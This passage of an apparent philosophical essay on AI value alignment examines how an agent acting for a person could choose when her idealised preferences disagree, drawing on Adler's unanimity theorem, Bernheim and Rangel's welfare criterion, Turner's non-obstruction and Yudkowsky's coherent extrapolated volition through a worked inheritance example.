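The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the two experiments. Part of it arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To allow for this, the researchers subtracted the share of random choosers who would have been consistent on the same menus. The gap then shrank from 14 percentage points to about 4, with scores of 0.57 for the forced group and 0.61 for the other. In a separate experiment with pairs of lotteries, they found no significant overall difference between the two groups.

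The results for indecisive people suggest that forced choice mainly affects those who find choosing hard, although those figures lack the same correction. About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once. A model of incomplete preferences fitted 81 per cent of these people better than the standard model did, but it fitted only 30 per cent of them perfectly. In the incomplete model, a person picks a headset only if she prefers it to every other headset on the menu, and otherwise defers. For example, one participant preferred each of two headsets to the same two others, but deferred when asked to choose between the first two.

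### Telling indecision from indifference

If Ana picks the hospital over the wetland half the time, she may be indifferent between them or torn. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out a similar problem with groups, where simple comparisons can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. It suggests collecting richer information, such as how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

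Further comparisons can sometimes help too. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, consider three reasons why a person's choices might vary. She may be indifferent, be unable to compare the options, or know what she likes best but occasionally try something else. Suppose Ana picks the music school half the time against the hospital and half the time against the bank, but always picks the hospital over the bank. As with the unranked pairs in her shared ranking, the two even splits can't both be ties. More plausibly, she can't compare the music school with either the hospital or the bank.

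This test can rule out indifference, but it can't prove that someone is undecided. If Ana picked the hospital over the wetland 99 times out of 100, the one exception would more likely be a slip or a passing mood than a sign of indecision. Ok and Tserenjigmid also leave out other explanations, including changes in taste.

A set of utility functions cannot represent every pattern of choice either. The unanimity ordering is always transitive, but *Ever since Ellsberg*, a 2026 study of choice under uncertainty, found incomplete and intransitive preferences together. Existing theories usually drop either completeness or transitivity and keep the other. A learner who fits a set of utility functions to such preference data has to treat the intransitive choices as errors, just as a learner who fits a single function treats signs of indecision as errors.

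### Measuring welfare when preferences are imprecise

Economists who advise governments often want to measure people's welfare by their preferences, but people's choices can be inconsistent. A common response is to estimate the consistent preferences a person would have if she were rational, and to treat choices that depart from them as mistakes. This modest form of idealisation corrects a person's poor reasoning about how to achieve her ends but leaves the ends unchanged.

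In *The precision fallacy*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2026) argues that this procedure can give a more precise answer than the facts support. She grants that rational people ought to have complete and consistent preferences. But a person may have several equally good ways to make her preferences precise, and neither the theory of rationality nor her own desires need determine which one she should choose. Until she chooses, her welfare may be indeterminate.

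Thoma gives the example of someone looking for a flat. The first flat is small and close to nature, with a medium commute. The second is medium-sized and far from nature, with a short commute. The third is large and a medium distance from nature, with a long commute. If she prefers whichever flat in a pair is better on more features, she prefers the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. She has to give up at least one of these preferences to be consistent, but perhaps nothing in her desires determines which.

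If she thinks further and refines what she wants from a home, there may then be a fact about which flat is best for her. But she may instead pick a ranking and stick to it just to stop deliberating, while her desires remain as unsettled as before. Thoma argues that her welfare could then still be indeterminate.

An adviser who insists on a precise ranking has to fill the gaps in a person's preferences, and the adviser's own values may influence the result. Thoma suggests that this happens when economists assume that shoppers really prefer the healthier of two foods, or correct people's choices towards risk neutrality. In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed an alternative that ranks one option above another only when a person chooses it consistently across contexts, setting aside choices that rest on clear mistakes. Like the unanimity ordering, this leaves some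 pairs unranked. Thoma recommends this approach to economists who want to respect people's own attitudes, and says that those who prefer a precise measure should admit that they are adding other values.

### What further questions cannot settle

All these methods use people's actual preferences, which can be more or less determinate than their extrapolated preferences. Ana may be torn between the hospital and the bank even though all three of her idealisations prefer the hospital. She may also firmly prefer the hospital to the wetland even though her idealisations disagree with each other. Allowing her to say "neither" records her present indecision more accurately, but it doesn't show which comparisons her idealisations would leave open.

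The difference between ignorance and indeterminacy also affects what more data can achieve. In the example of health and nature, Ana's answers put her weight between 1/3 and 1/2. If she has one definite weight, such as 0.42, the set of possible weights reflects the learner's ignorance, and good questions can narrow it as closely around that weight as needed.

Suppose a learner could also question the idealised Anas. It might infer from their answers that the city Ana's weight is between 0.44 and 0.5 and the farm Ana's is between 0.34 and 0.4. More questions could narrow these ranges to 0.45 and 0.38, but the two weights would remain different. The city Ana would still prefer (4, 0) to (0, 3), since her weight is above 3/7, and the farm Ana would still prefer (0, 3). If both idealisations are admissible, a learner that eliminated functions until one was left would discard preferences with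 as good a claim to count as those it kept.

Questioning may also change the preferences it is meant to reveal. In the headset experiments, Costa-Gomes and colleagues estimated that the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5 per cent with each new menu in the forced group, with no clear change in the other group. The forced participants may have been discovering what they already preferred or settling on an answer because they had to give one, and their choices would look much the same either way. A long series of questions could therefore leave Ana with a single consistent weight even if nothing about her had favoured that weight beforehand.

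## Arguments for counting only unanimous rankings

An agent who knew how all three idealised Anas ranked the five options could settle more than the six comparisons in the shared core. A majority vote among them, for example, settles all ten comparisons, ranking the hospital first, followed by the wetland, the music school, the bank and speculation. There are two formal arguments, one from voting theory and one from welfare economics, that the agent should still count only the rankings that every idealisation supports.

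### Idealised advisers as voters

Matthew Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, starts from theories on which moral facts consist in what a group of idealised advisers would prefer. Railton holds such a theory of right and wrong, alongside his theory of a person's good. He holds that an act is wrong if people in general would disapprove of allowing it, once they were fully informed and considered everyone's well-being impartially. If the advisers disagree, such a theory needs a rule for combining their rankings into a single ranking of what is better.

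Some theorists deny that the advisers could disagree. The philosopher Michael Smith argues that fully rational people must converge, because part of what makes a desire rational is that other people could see its justification. Adler imagines two well-informed people who disagree about painting. One prefers Renaissance painting and the other prefers modern painting, each because it fits values they have held since childhood. Each can follow the other's justification, but they still disagree.

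Adler allows the advisers' rankings and the final ranking to be incomplete, but requires them all to be transitive. A profile is a list of rankings, one for each adviser. The rule must give a result for every profile that the advisers could have had, because a law connecting preferences to moral facts should also cover cases in which the preferences were different. Adler then proposes five axioms:

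- Weak Pareto: if every adviser strictly prefers x to y, then x is better than y.
- Intermediate Pareto: if every adviser ranks x at least as high as y, then x is at least as good as y.
- Anonymity: if the advisers exchange rankings with one another, the result stays the same.
- Independence: how x compares with y depends only on how each adviser ranks x against y. (This is a different condition from the independence axiom for lotteries.)
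- Across-situation ranking consistency: if the advisers' rankings of one set of options follow the same pattern as their rankings of another set, the two results follow the same pattern too.

The Pareto axioms and anonymity reflect the idea that the advisers' preferences determine the moral facts. If they do, the advisers can't all be wrong, and none can be an expert whose opinion counts for more. Adler finds support for independence in ordinary moral talk. For example, whether the government is also considering a health policy shouldn't affect whether a policy that makes people happier but limits their choices is better than one with the opposite effects. Under the consistency axiom, the subject matter can affect the result only through the advisers' preferences.

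### Why only unanimity survives

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options and every profile is possible, a rule that always gives a complete ranking can satisfy weak Pareto and independence only if one person's preferences always prevail. In 1984, John Weymark showed that this impossibility disappears if the final ranking can be incomplete. Adler extends Weymark's result to advisers whose own rankings have gaps. If every profile is possible and there are three or more options, the only rule that satisfies the two Pareto axioms, anonymity and independence is the Unanimity Rule. It ranks x at least as high as y if and only if every adviser does. For Ana, it yields the unanimity ordering.

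We can use Ana's options to show why a majority cannot prevail. Suppose the hospital is better than the wetland whenever the city Ana and the philosopher Ana prefer the hospital and the farm Ana prefers the wetland. Now suppose the first two rank the hospital above the wetland and the wetland above the bank, while the farm Ana ranks the wetland above both of the others. The hospital is better than the wetland by assumption, and the wetland is better than the bank by weak Pareto, so the hospital is better than the bank by transitivity. We have not specified how the farm Ana ranks the hospital against the bank, so by independence the other two prevail on that pair whatever she thinks. Similar steps extend their power to every pair, and anonymity gives the same power to any two of the three Anas.

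Letting any two of the three Anas outvote the third can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the farm Ana valued the music school at 2 and the hospital at 1, instead of the reverse. Two of the three would then prefer the music school to the hospital, two would prefer the hospital to the wetland, and two would prefer the wetland to the music school. Each project would be better than the next in a circle, which is impossible in a transitive ranking.

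The rule also can't treat every split as a tie, because the hospital and the bank would then both tie with the music school and so with each other. Pairs that split the advisers therefore have to stay unranked. The rest of Adler's proof shows that an adviser who leaves a pair unranked also blocks the others from ranking it. The rankings that nobody blocks then follow from Intermediate Pareto.

Adler's theorem implies that an option is better when some advisers prefer it and the rest are indifferent, although Adler does not assume this. The trust that would build the music school with probability 0.8 therefore ranks above the bank. Someone who thinks that even this mild disagreement should leave the options unranked can replace intermediate Pareto with a weaker axiom, which requires a tie only when every adviser is indifferent. Adler reports that this allows a wider family of rules, including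 one on which x is better than y only if every adviser strictly prefers x. No rule in this family lets a majority outvote a dissenter.

### Ways around the theorem

If there are only two options, majority rule satisfies both Pareto axioms, anonymity and independence. With more options, it can still satisfy them if the possible profiles are suitably restricted, for example if the number of advisers is odd, each has a complete ranking, and their rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if we can arrange the options in a line so that each adviser likes them less the further they are from her favourite in either direction.

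Ana's idealisations happen to meet this condition if the options are ordered music school, hospital, wetland, bank, speculation. The city Ana's values fall from each option to the next. The farm Ana's values rise up to the wetland and the philosopher Ana's up to the hospital, and both then fall. A majority vote among them therefore produces no circle. The altered farm Ana broke the pattern because she valued the hospital less than the options on either side of it.

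Adler agrees that some profiles are impossible. If three options differ only in whether no babies, ten babies or 100,000 babies are tortured, it is hard to believe that any idealised adviser would prefer the last. But the consistency axiom limits how much this helps avoid the Unanimity Rule. Suppose that, for each number of options, every profile is possible in at least one situation. The Unanimity Rule must hold in those situations, and consistency then extends it to every other situation with more than two options.

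Another response is to give up independence, as the Borda rule does by awarding points for each option's place in each ranking. With four points for first place and none for fifth, Ana's hospital scores 10 and her wetland 9. Now add two slightly worse wetlands, which every Ana ranks just below the original one. Only the farm Ana ranks all three wetlands above the hospital. With seven options, first place earns six points, and the original wetland scores 15 to the hospital's 14. No Ana has changed how she ranks the hospital against the original wetland, but adding the two worse wetlands has reversed which of them scores higher.

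Adler thinks there is still an indirect case for giving up independence. The Unanimity Rule turns disagreement into gaps in the ranking so readily that someone who initially found independence attractive might reject it after seeing what it implies.

A more radical option is to drop both independence and consistency and count how strongly each adviser prefers one option to another. Adler doubts that moral preferences have strengths of the required kind. It would be odd to tell someone to give to Oxfam instead of Greenpeace because preventing hunger makes a bigger difference to his "moral satisfaction". Adler accepts such comparisons for well-being, where it is normal to say that curing a man's headaches would improve his life more than a larger television would. His doubt therefore has less force if Ana's idealisations concern her own good. But counting strengths would require comparing how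 strongly the city Ana and the farm Ana prefer their options, and their utilities have no common scale.

### When the advisers are versions of one person

Adler's advisers are distinct people who actually exist. Ana's are versions of her that never existed, so the axioms need a fresh defence.

The Pareto axioms are secure if idealised preferences make things good for Ana and the set includes every admissible idealisation. If the idealisations are only evidence of what is good for her, they could all be wrong in the same way. Independence seems as plausible as before, since two extra wetlands are no more relevant to the original comparison when the advisers are all versions of Ana.

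Anonymity is harder to defend. Different people have an equal claim to respect, but the city Ana and the farm Ana are versions of one person. Someone might reasonably give more weight to whichever is closer to the actual Ana. They may also differ in expertise, since one knows concert halls and the other knows wetlands. Adler can rule out experts because his advisers' preferences determine the facts and he assumes that the advisers are well informed. But Ana's idealisations each lack experiences that the others have. It isn't clear that they could exchange rankings, because a farm childhood that produced the city Ana's preferences might count as a different idealisation.

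One reply is that admissible idealisations have equally good claims by definition. Even without anonymity, Weymark's result, as Adler adapts it, implies that some group of advisers prevails whenever all its members strictly prefer x to y, and that each member can prevent a ranking that goes against her own strict preference. Other advisers can make a difference only where some member of the group has no strict preference. Anonymity is needed only to show that this group includes everyone.

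Even without the axiom, therefore, an agent couldn't give the farm Ana half as much weight as the others. She would either keep her full veto or lose it, so any dispute about weights would be about which idealisations belong in the set.

The assumption that every profile is possible looks more vulnerable. Ana's idealisations all start from the same person, and perhaps no admissible idealisation of her could put speculation first. A theorist could also consider only how to combine the three rankings that Ana's idealisations actually have. Independence would then have no effect, because it constrains a rule by comparing one profile with another. A majority vote would give Ana a complete ranking, but it would not be a general method, because it would fail for someone whose idealisations produced a cycle of majority preferences.

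### Respecting every choice

Economists face a similar problem when a person's choices vary with circumstances that don't seem to matter. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the working paper behind their 2009 article, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe each choice by its menu and the conditions under which the person chooses, such as the time, the order of the options or the default. They say a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available, under any conditions the economist treats as relevant to her welfare.

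Ana's idealisations can serve as these conditions. Suppose each idealised Ana could face every menu and always chose what she valued most. Ana would then unambiguously choose x over y exactly when x was determinately better. Bernheim and Rangel prove this generally, for any set of conditions under which a person maximises a utility function. Their relation also applies to people who don't maximise anything.

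The unambiguous choice relation has no cycles. Suppose someone unambiguously chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. She could not choose anything from a menu of all three, because each option would appear with another that she unambiguously chose over it. The proof assumes only that people choose something from every menu and that the economist considers every finite menu.

Avoiding circles does not guarantee transitivity. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a person offered two options at a time chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, but she chooses a when all three are available. She unambiguously chooses a over b and b over c, but a and c are unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available. Transitivity cannot fail this way if each condition has its own utility function, as in Ana's case.

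The main argument for Bernheim and Rangel's relation is that it never ranks another option on the menu above the one the person chose. A relation that ranked nothing would also have this property, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that theirs is the most discerning one that does. If another relation ranks x above y and theirs does not, the person must have chosen y at least once when x was available, so the other relation lacks this property.

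If every choice is respected, an option can still count as best for a person even though he didn't choose it from the menu in question. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam when it is the only flavour or one of two, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Under their relation, taking nothing may be best for him, since he chose it from the large menu, but strawberry may also be best, since he chose it over every alternative on the smaller menus.

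### A choice that changes with time

Bernheim and Rangel apply the relation to people whose choices change as a reward gets closer. In a standard model, a person deciding at time t values her consumption c from then on as

u(cₜ) + β[δu(cₜ₊₁) + δ²u(cₜ₊₂) + …]

where δ is an ordinary discount for each period of delay and β, which is less than 1, reduces the value of everything that is not immediate.

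Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. On Monday, a woman compares a reward worth 6 units of utility on Tuesday with one worth 10 on Wednesday. Neither is immediate, so she values them at 3 and 5 and prefers to wait. On Tuesday, the first reward is worth 6 and the second is still worth 5, so she takes the first.

Bernheim and Rangel leave the two rewards unranked because they think that choices can't settle which preference should prevail. One could argue for Monday's preference because it is free of temptation, or for Tuesday's because people properly appreciate a reward only when it is at hand. Asking the woman which choice should count wouldn't settle the question, because she would have to answer by Monday, and her answer would be another judgment made at a distance.

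They also show that, in this model, a person unambiguously chooses one stream of consumption over another exactly when the first stream's value, measured from the first period and discounted by βδ for every period of delay, is higher than the value her own formula gives the second. In the example, Wednesday's reward counts for a quarter of its utility and Tuesday's for half, so Wednesday's reward must be worth more than 12 to rank above Tuesday's. It would also have to be worth more than 12 for the woman to wait for it on Tuesday.

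The required reward grows quickly with delay. A reward on Saturday would have to be worth more than 96, because the woman might face the decision in stages. With enough tempting alternatives along the way, she could foresee on Monday that she would not wait until Saturday, and commit herself to Tuesday's reward instead. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion may settle little about long-term decisions such as saving for retirement, unless the economist has reason to exclude some choices as suspect.

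### Bernheim's later view

In 2008, Bernheim and Rangel suggested that choices deserve respect simply because they are choices, whether or not they reflect some underlying aim. In 2016, Bernheim wrote that he no longer fully agreed with all his earlier positions, and he gave the theory a new foundation. He now defers to the judgments behind people's choices. On this view, people are the best judges of their own ends, and also of the means to those ends when they understand what the means will bring about. If Norma picks a box of pears over a box of apples because she misremembers the pears as bananas, her choice doesn't show that she prefers pears to apples.

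Bernheim also denies that people have "true preferences" that their choices express imperfectly. He thinks people weigh the different aspects of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question. They may do so differently in different circumstances without misunderstanding anything. This brings his theory closer to Ana's case, where several conflicting rankings have equal standing.

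The relation itself stays the same, but Bernheim gives a new argument for it. He proposes three requirements for a criterion of welfare:

- It never runs in a circle.
- It ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available.
- It never ranks another option on the menu above one that the person chose, once the economist has set aside mistaken choices.

Unambiguous choice is the only criterion that meets all three requirements. The second brings in every unambiguous choice, and the third excludes any further rankings. Bernheim accepts the resulting imprecision. If the lowest price at which a man would sell his football tickets varies between 50 and 60 dollars, Bernheim concludes that using the tickets benefits him by 50 to 60 dollars.

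### Sugden's objection and Thoma's reply

*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2021) defends this theory against the economist Robert Sugden. Sugden criticises economists who assume that an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences lies behind people's inconsistent choices. For example, a cafeteria customer might take whichever snack is at eye level. The snack's position draws her attention to some of its features, and this explains her choice however the shelves are arranged. The explanation gives no basis for calling one choice rational and another a mistake. Sugden adds that even a perfect reasoner might choose differently in different contexts.

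Sugden extends this criticism to Bernheim and Rangel because their relation, though incomplete, does not vary with context. Thoma takes him to be asking why welfare should not depend on context if choice does.

Thoma agrees that this would be a serious problem if unambiguous choices were supposed to reveal the preferences of an inner rational agent. But a person's interests may instead consist in her desires for features of the options, such as taste, health and low cost. As in Thoma's example of the three flats, these desires may not determine which option is better for her. Each of her choices then reflects one permissible way to combine them. If she always chooses one snack over another, the first appears to serve her desires better however she combines them. If her choices vary, an inner agent isn't needed to explain this, because there may be no fact about which snack is better for her,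 or the economist may lack the evidence to identify a mistake.

Sugden's criterion counts a person as better off when she gains options without losing any. It leaves many comparisons open, because it does not rank two sets of options if each contains an option the other lacks.

Thoma's defence requires preferences that a person could reach by reasoning well from her present desires, without changing the fundamental ones. This condition matters for extrapolated preferences because merely hypothetical preferences may be irrelevant to a person's present interests. A fully informed filmgoer, for example, has no wish to look up session times because she already knows them.

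Ana's years of moral philosophy might meet this condition, but her two childhoods probably don't, because they would give her different fundamental desires. The city Ana and the farm Ana have also never made a choice that an agent could overrule. If they have a veto, it must be because they are admissible idealisations, and the principle of respecting people's choices does not explain why they are admissible.

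### Vetoes and gaps

Both arguments lead to the conclusion that no perspective may overrule another. Bernheim and Rangel more or less assume this, so anyone who thinks that several idealisations may outvote one will reject their requirement that a criterion never overrule a choice. Adler's argument is harder to dismiss because he doesn't mention a veto in any of his axioms. To resist it, one must reject an axiom or deny that every profile is possible. The latter seems more promising when the preferences belong to versions of a single person.

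Both arguments also have the drawback of leaving gaps in the ranking. Bernheim and Rangel prove that these gaps shrink as a person's choices come closer to maximising a single utility function, so small conflicts do little harm. Larger conflicts can leave many comparisons unsettled, and the economist Michael Mandler has shown how extensive this indecision can be when preferences are incomplete.

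## From the shared ranking to a choice

The unanimity ordering leaves the hospital, the music school and the wetland unranked relative to one another, but someone acting for Ana has only one inheritance to spend. Telling this agent to act only on robust agreement among the idealisations doesn't settle the matter, because the instruction could mean at least four things:

- Choose an option that is best on every idealisation.
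- Choose an option that is determinately better than the default, which is what happens if the agent does nothing.
- Choose an undominated option, meaning one to which no other available option is determinately better.
- Choose an option that is best on at least one idealisation.

No option is best on every idealisation, because the three Anas have different first choices. An agent required to choose such an option could not act at all. Even leaving the money in the bank would violate the requirement, since each of the three Anas prefers something else.

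If the bank is the default, the hospital and the wetland are determinately better than it. The music school is not, because the philosopher Ana values it at −1. But all three are undominated, and they are also the options that are best on at least one idealisation.

An option can be determinately better than the default and still be a poor choice. Suppose a builder offers a cheaper hospital worth (5, 1, 3). All three Anas prefer it to the bank, but they all like the original hospital better. An agent who wants to improve on the default therefore also needs to check that the chosen option is undominated.

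### A clinic that no idealisation ranks first

Among Ana's five options, the undominated ones are exactly those that are best on at least one idealisation. This stops being true if she can also fund a clinic worth (5, 5, 2).

| Rule | Original five options | With the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Best on every idealisation | None | None |
| Determinately better than the bank | Hospital, wetland | Hospital, wetland, clinic |
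| Undominated | Hospital, music school, wetland | Hospital, music school, wetland, clinic |
| Best on at least one idealisation | Hospital, music school, wetland | Hospital, music school, wetland |

No other option is determinately better than the clinic, because the farm Ana prefers the clinic to the hospital and the music school, and the city Ana prefers it to the wetland. Yet each Ana's favourite is some option other than the clinic. "Something is better than the clinic" is therefore true on all three idealisations, although no particular option is better on all three. Whether the agent may fund the clinic depends on which of these two facts matters for permissibility.

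The philosopher Isaac Levi required a choice to be best on at least one member of the set. He called options that pass this test admissible, a different use of the word from "admissible idealisation", and chose among them by comparing their worst cases. Levi also wanted the set to contain all the weighted averages of its members, as Robert Williams notes in *Decision making under indeterminacy* (2013). With those averages included, the clinic is admissible. When the city and farm Anas' values are weighted equally, it scores 5, ahead of the music school at 4.5. It comes first whenever the city Ana has between 1/3 and 4/7 of the weight and the farm Ana has the rest.

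Adding averages of a set's members to the set leaves the unanimity ordering unchanged but can change which options are best according to at least one member. Two sets can therefore produce the same shared ranking but permit different choices, so someone who knows only the ranking cannot apply Levi's test.

Allowing averages does not make every compromise permissible. Suppose the only clinic on offer is a smaller one worth (4, 3.5, 0.5). No sure option dominates it, but an even chance of the music school or the wetland is worth (4.5, 4, 1), which is better on every idealisation. So on any average, either the music school or the wetland is better than the small clinic. In general, with finitely many options and idealisations, an option is best on some average exactly when no lottery over the options is determinately better. This gives an agent who could use a lottery a reason to allow averages,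 because the extra options they permit are never ones that a lottery would improve on under every idealisation of Ana.

### When an average deserves a place in the set

Williams rejects automatically including averages in the set when its members represent indeterminacy. His example is a patient on the border between life and death. Giving no treatment is best if the patient is dead, and an excellent, expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive. A mediocre, cheap treatment is best in neither case. If doctors merely didn't know whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge. But if there is no fact of the matter, Williams holds that they must choose between the expensive treatment and none. On the corresponding view of Ana's case, choosing the clinic is impermissible.

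Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, reaches a different result for conflicting values. He considers someone who can give goods either to an arts charity, producing 20 units of artistic benefit, or to a homelessness charity, producing 25 units of relief from suffering. It is indeterminate how much weight each kind of benefit deserves. Suppose the weight on the arts could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on relief. At 0.4, the arts gift scores 8 and the other gift 15; at 0.6, they score 12 and 10. Every weight in between is also a candidate for the right one, so the set includes the averages from the start.

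Suppose Ana's indeterminacy took this form, with 40 to 60 per cent of the weight on the city Ana's values and the rest on the farm Ana's. The clinic would be best at most of the permitted weights, and the music school would be best at the others. The hospital and the wetland would not be best at any. Only two choices would therefore be allowed, and one of them would be the compromise that the patient example would rule out.

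So an average belongs in the set only if an admissible idealisation produces it. A childhood in a small town surrounded by farmland might have given Ana values halfway between those of the city and farm Anas. If that childhood is an admissible idealisation, these values belong in the set and the agent may fund the clinic. If no admissible idealisation produces them, the average is only the theorist's calculation from the preferences of the city and farm Anas.

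### Dependence on the default

Suppose Ana's inheritance will go to the wetland unless the agent intervenes. Nothing is determinately better than the wetland, because the farm Ana prefers it to every alternative. An agent who acts only to improve on the default will therefore let the money go there. It would also let the money go to the hospital or the music school if either were the default, even though the three Anas' values are the same in each case.

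Truman Bewley's theory of incomplete beliefs includes a rule of this kind, which he called inertia. A person keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability distribution she considers possible. Bewley added inertia as a separate assumption about behaviour, since incomplete preferences don't imply that people keep the status quo. If the agent applies inertia to Ana's case, it keeps the default unless another option is better on every idealisation.

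One reason to adopt the rule is that an agent needs a justification for changing something on another person's behalf. The agent can justify a switch from the bank to the hospital to all three Anas, but the farm Ana can object to a switch from the wetland to the hospital. However, the city Ana can object to keeping the wetland, which gives her 1 point when the music school would give her 8. Her claim to speak for the real Ana is as good as the farm Ana's, and inertia overrides her objection only because the money happened to be going to the wetland already.

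The rule also gives power to whoever sets the default. A relative who redirected the money to the wetland before the agent took over would have settled the outcome. A small change in the default can matter even if nobody interferes. If bank charges would consume the money, making the default worth (−2, −2, −2), the music school would be determinately better than doing nothing, because the philosopher Ana's −1 would then be an improvement on −2.

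### Non-obstruction

The AI researcher Alex Turner proposed a related condition for AI systems in 2020, called non-obstruction. It asks whether turning a system on would leave a person less able to pursue any of a range of goals. Let S be the set of goals she might have, and let V(P) be the payoff she can expect if her goal is P and she follows her best plan for achieving it. The system is non-obstructive with respect to S if

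V(P) with the system on ≥ V(P) with the system off, for every goal P in S.

Like inertia, this requires doing no worse than the default by any member of a set, but here the person responds according to her own goal. Turner illustrates this with a game in which a person can reach doughnuts or dogs without the AI, while the AI would bring about pancakes. Turning the AI on is fine for someone who likes pancakes best, but it obstructs anyone who prefers doughnuts or dogs. An AI that left the person in control could avoid obstructing any of these goals without knowing which one she had.

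Suppose that, with the agent switched off, Ana will spend the money herself. With the city Ana's values, she will fund the music school and get 8. With the farm Ana's, she will fund the wetland and get 7, and with the philosopher Ana's, she will fund the hospital and get 4. An agent that builds the hospital immediately gives her 6, 2 or 4, respectively. This is determinately better than leaving the money in the bank for good, but it obstructs two of the three goals. An agent that only handled the paperwork for whatever she chose would obstruct none of them.

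Turner's main reason for the condition is that designers can't specify what people want, so they should protect people's ability to pursue many possible goals. This reasoning applies to Ana if she will eventually hold one of the three sets of values. But if the farm Ana is only a person she might have been, the real Ana will never use the freedom to pursue the farm Ana's goals, and protecting that freedom doesn't obviously help her.

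The condition also has the problem of the default, because it compares outcomes with what would happen without the system. Turner acknowledges that if people were already doomed without the system, a system that killed them would count as non-obstructive. A friendly system whose activation set off a nuclear bomb would count as obstructive. A system that hid and did nothing would pass, so non-obstruction limits the harm an agent may do but does not specify how it should help.

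### Spread, muddle and the rules of CEV

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has its own rules for acting when extrapolation gives no clear answer. In a 2008 comment, he explained that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated person's wishes, which need not all agree. Where extrapolation could settle on any of several answers, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open", keeping good enough futures available instead of choosing between them.

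In the original proposal, Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways a volition can be unclear. Spread is unpredictability. If you have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, your volition has spread, whether the cause is quantum randomness, an unknown fact or a calculation nobody can carry out. Muddle is self-contradiction. If you would not want a banana once you had one, but would complain if you didn't get one, your volition is muddled.

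Spread therefore includes both ignorance that better prediction could remove and divergence that would remain. It also comes with probabilities, whereas Ana's case includes no probability that the farm Ana is the right one to listen to. Each individual Ana has a consistent ranking, so none of them is muddled.

CEV does not require unanimity, but gives more weight to agreement that is widely shared or strongly held, and less to muddled opposition. Yudkowsky says a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. A similar rule for Ana might permit the music school, which the city Ana values at 8 and the philosopher Ana only slightly dislikes. This rule would require comparing how strongly different Anas feel, which the unanimity ordering avoids.

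How much agreement is needed depends on what the AI would do with it. Preventing a narrow range of futures takes less agreement than steering humanity into one. Spread, muddle and distance all weaken a recommendation faster than they weaken a warning. If the farm Ana had liked speculation, the objections of the other two Anas might still be enough to rule it out. Those two also prefer the hospital to the wetland, but that might not be enough to justify building the hospital.

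The asymmetry resembles inertia, but it is a matter of degree. It also requires a way to measure how narrow a range of futures is. Without one, "prevent everything except the hospital" could be mistaken for a warning, even though it describes the same result as "build the hospital" and excludes just as many futures.

When humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait. An agent could similarly hold Ana's money while she thinks. This differs from the bank option in the table, which leaves the money in the bank permanently. Waiting makes sense if Ana will decide or circumstances will change, although delay may also do harm. If nobody ever decides, the money stays in the bank, which is determinately worse for her than the hospital.

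When spread and muddle are too great, the AI must not guess but should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, so that a failed extrapolation fails "visibly and safely". This assumes that stopping is safe. If speculation were the default outcome, an agent who stopped because the Anas disagreed about the hospital and the wetland would leave Ana with the outcome they all rank last.

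Yudkowsky revised part of this scheme before finishing the essay. He came to see the rules about agreement and influence as features of a pleasant world to live in, which the starting procedure need not include. He worried that requiring broad agreement for every large change would make it too hard to move away from the programmers' first design. That design would then benefit from inertia, as the wetland does when it is Ana's default.

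### When it is indeterminate what one ought to do

An agent who has removed the dominated options may still have several left and no time to wait. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams asks what to do in such cases. In one of his examples, you drunkenly told Mary you would vote for her, in words that were a borderline case of promising. You remember everything, so no further fact would show whether you promised. If you ought to vote for her exactly when you promised to, it is indeterminate whether you ought to. This gives you no usable advice, so Williams looks for a second sense of "ought" that does.

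Suppose that, in the objective sense, Ana's agent ought to choose whatever is best for her, and that the set contains only the three idealisations. It is then indeterminate whether the agent ought to fund the hospital, the music school or the wetland. But it is determinate that the agent ought not to fund the clinic, since something else is better on every idealisation. The theories that Williams considers would have different consequences:

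| Theory | Choices it permits |
|---|---|
| Indeterminacy is a kind of uncertainty (equal probabilities, common scale) | Hospital or clinic |
| Indeterminate claims are neither true nor false, or both | Hospital, music school or wetland |
| Truth comes in degrees (equal shares) | Hospital, music school or wetland |
| The agent makes up its mind | Hospital, music school or wetland, with a commitment to one idealisation |

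### Treating indeterminacy as uncertainty

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. If he is right, the agent could treat the three Anas as equally probable candidates and maximise expected utility. If the three Anas' numbers shared a scale, the hospital and the clinic would tie at 4, ahead of the wetland at about 3.7 and the music school at about 2.7. The slightest improvement to the clinic would break the tie. Williams notes that this fits badly with Ruth Chang's account of hard choices, in which adding a penny to one side leaves the choice as hard as before.

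Williams also doubts that Williamson's theory works for moral words. The theory explains our ignorance of a word's boundary by saying that small changes in how people use the word would move it. But if two communities applied "permissible" differently, they would seem to disagree about what is permissible, not to be discussing different things. Williams finds more promise in a theory from Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron, on which the world itself can be unsettled, as it may be about whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow. On their theory, ordinary uncertainty is still the right attitude to such questions.

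Even then, the agent may not be entitled to average. Williams thinks people should average over uncertainty about facts but not over uncertainty about what is valuable. For example, an outcome might be equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, while an alternative is worth 0.8. If the uncertainty is factual, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5 and the alternative is better. If the uncertainty is about values, the outcome has an expected value of either 1 or 0, and the person can't tell which. The question of which Ana determines what is good for her looks like a question about values. If so, the calculation that favours the hospital and the clinic gives the agent no guidance.

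### Gaps, gluts and degrees

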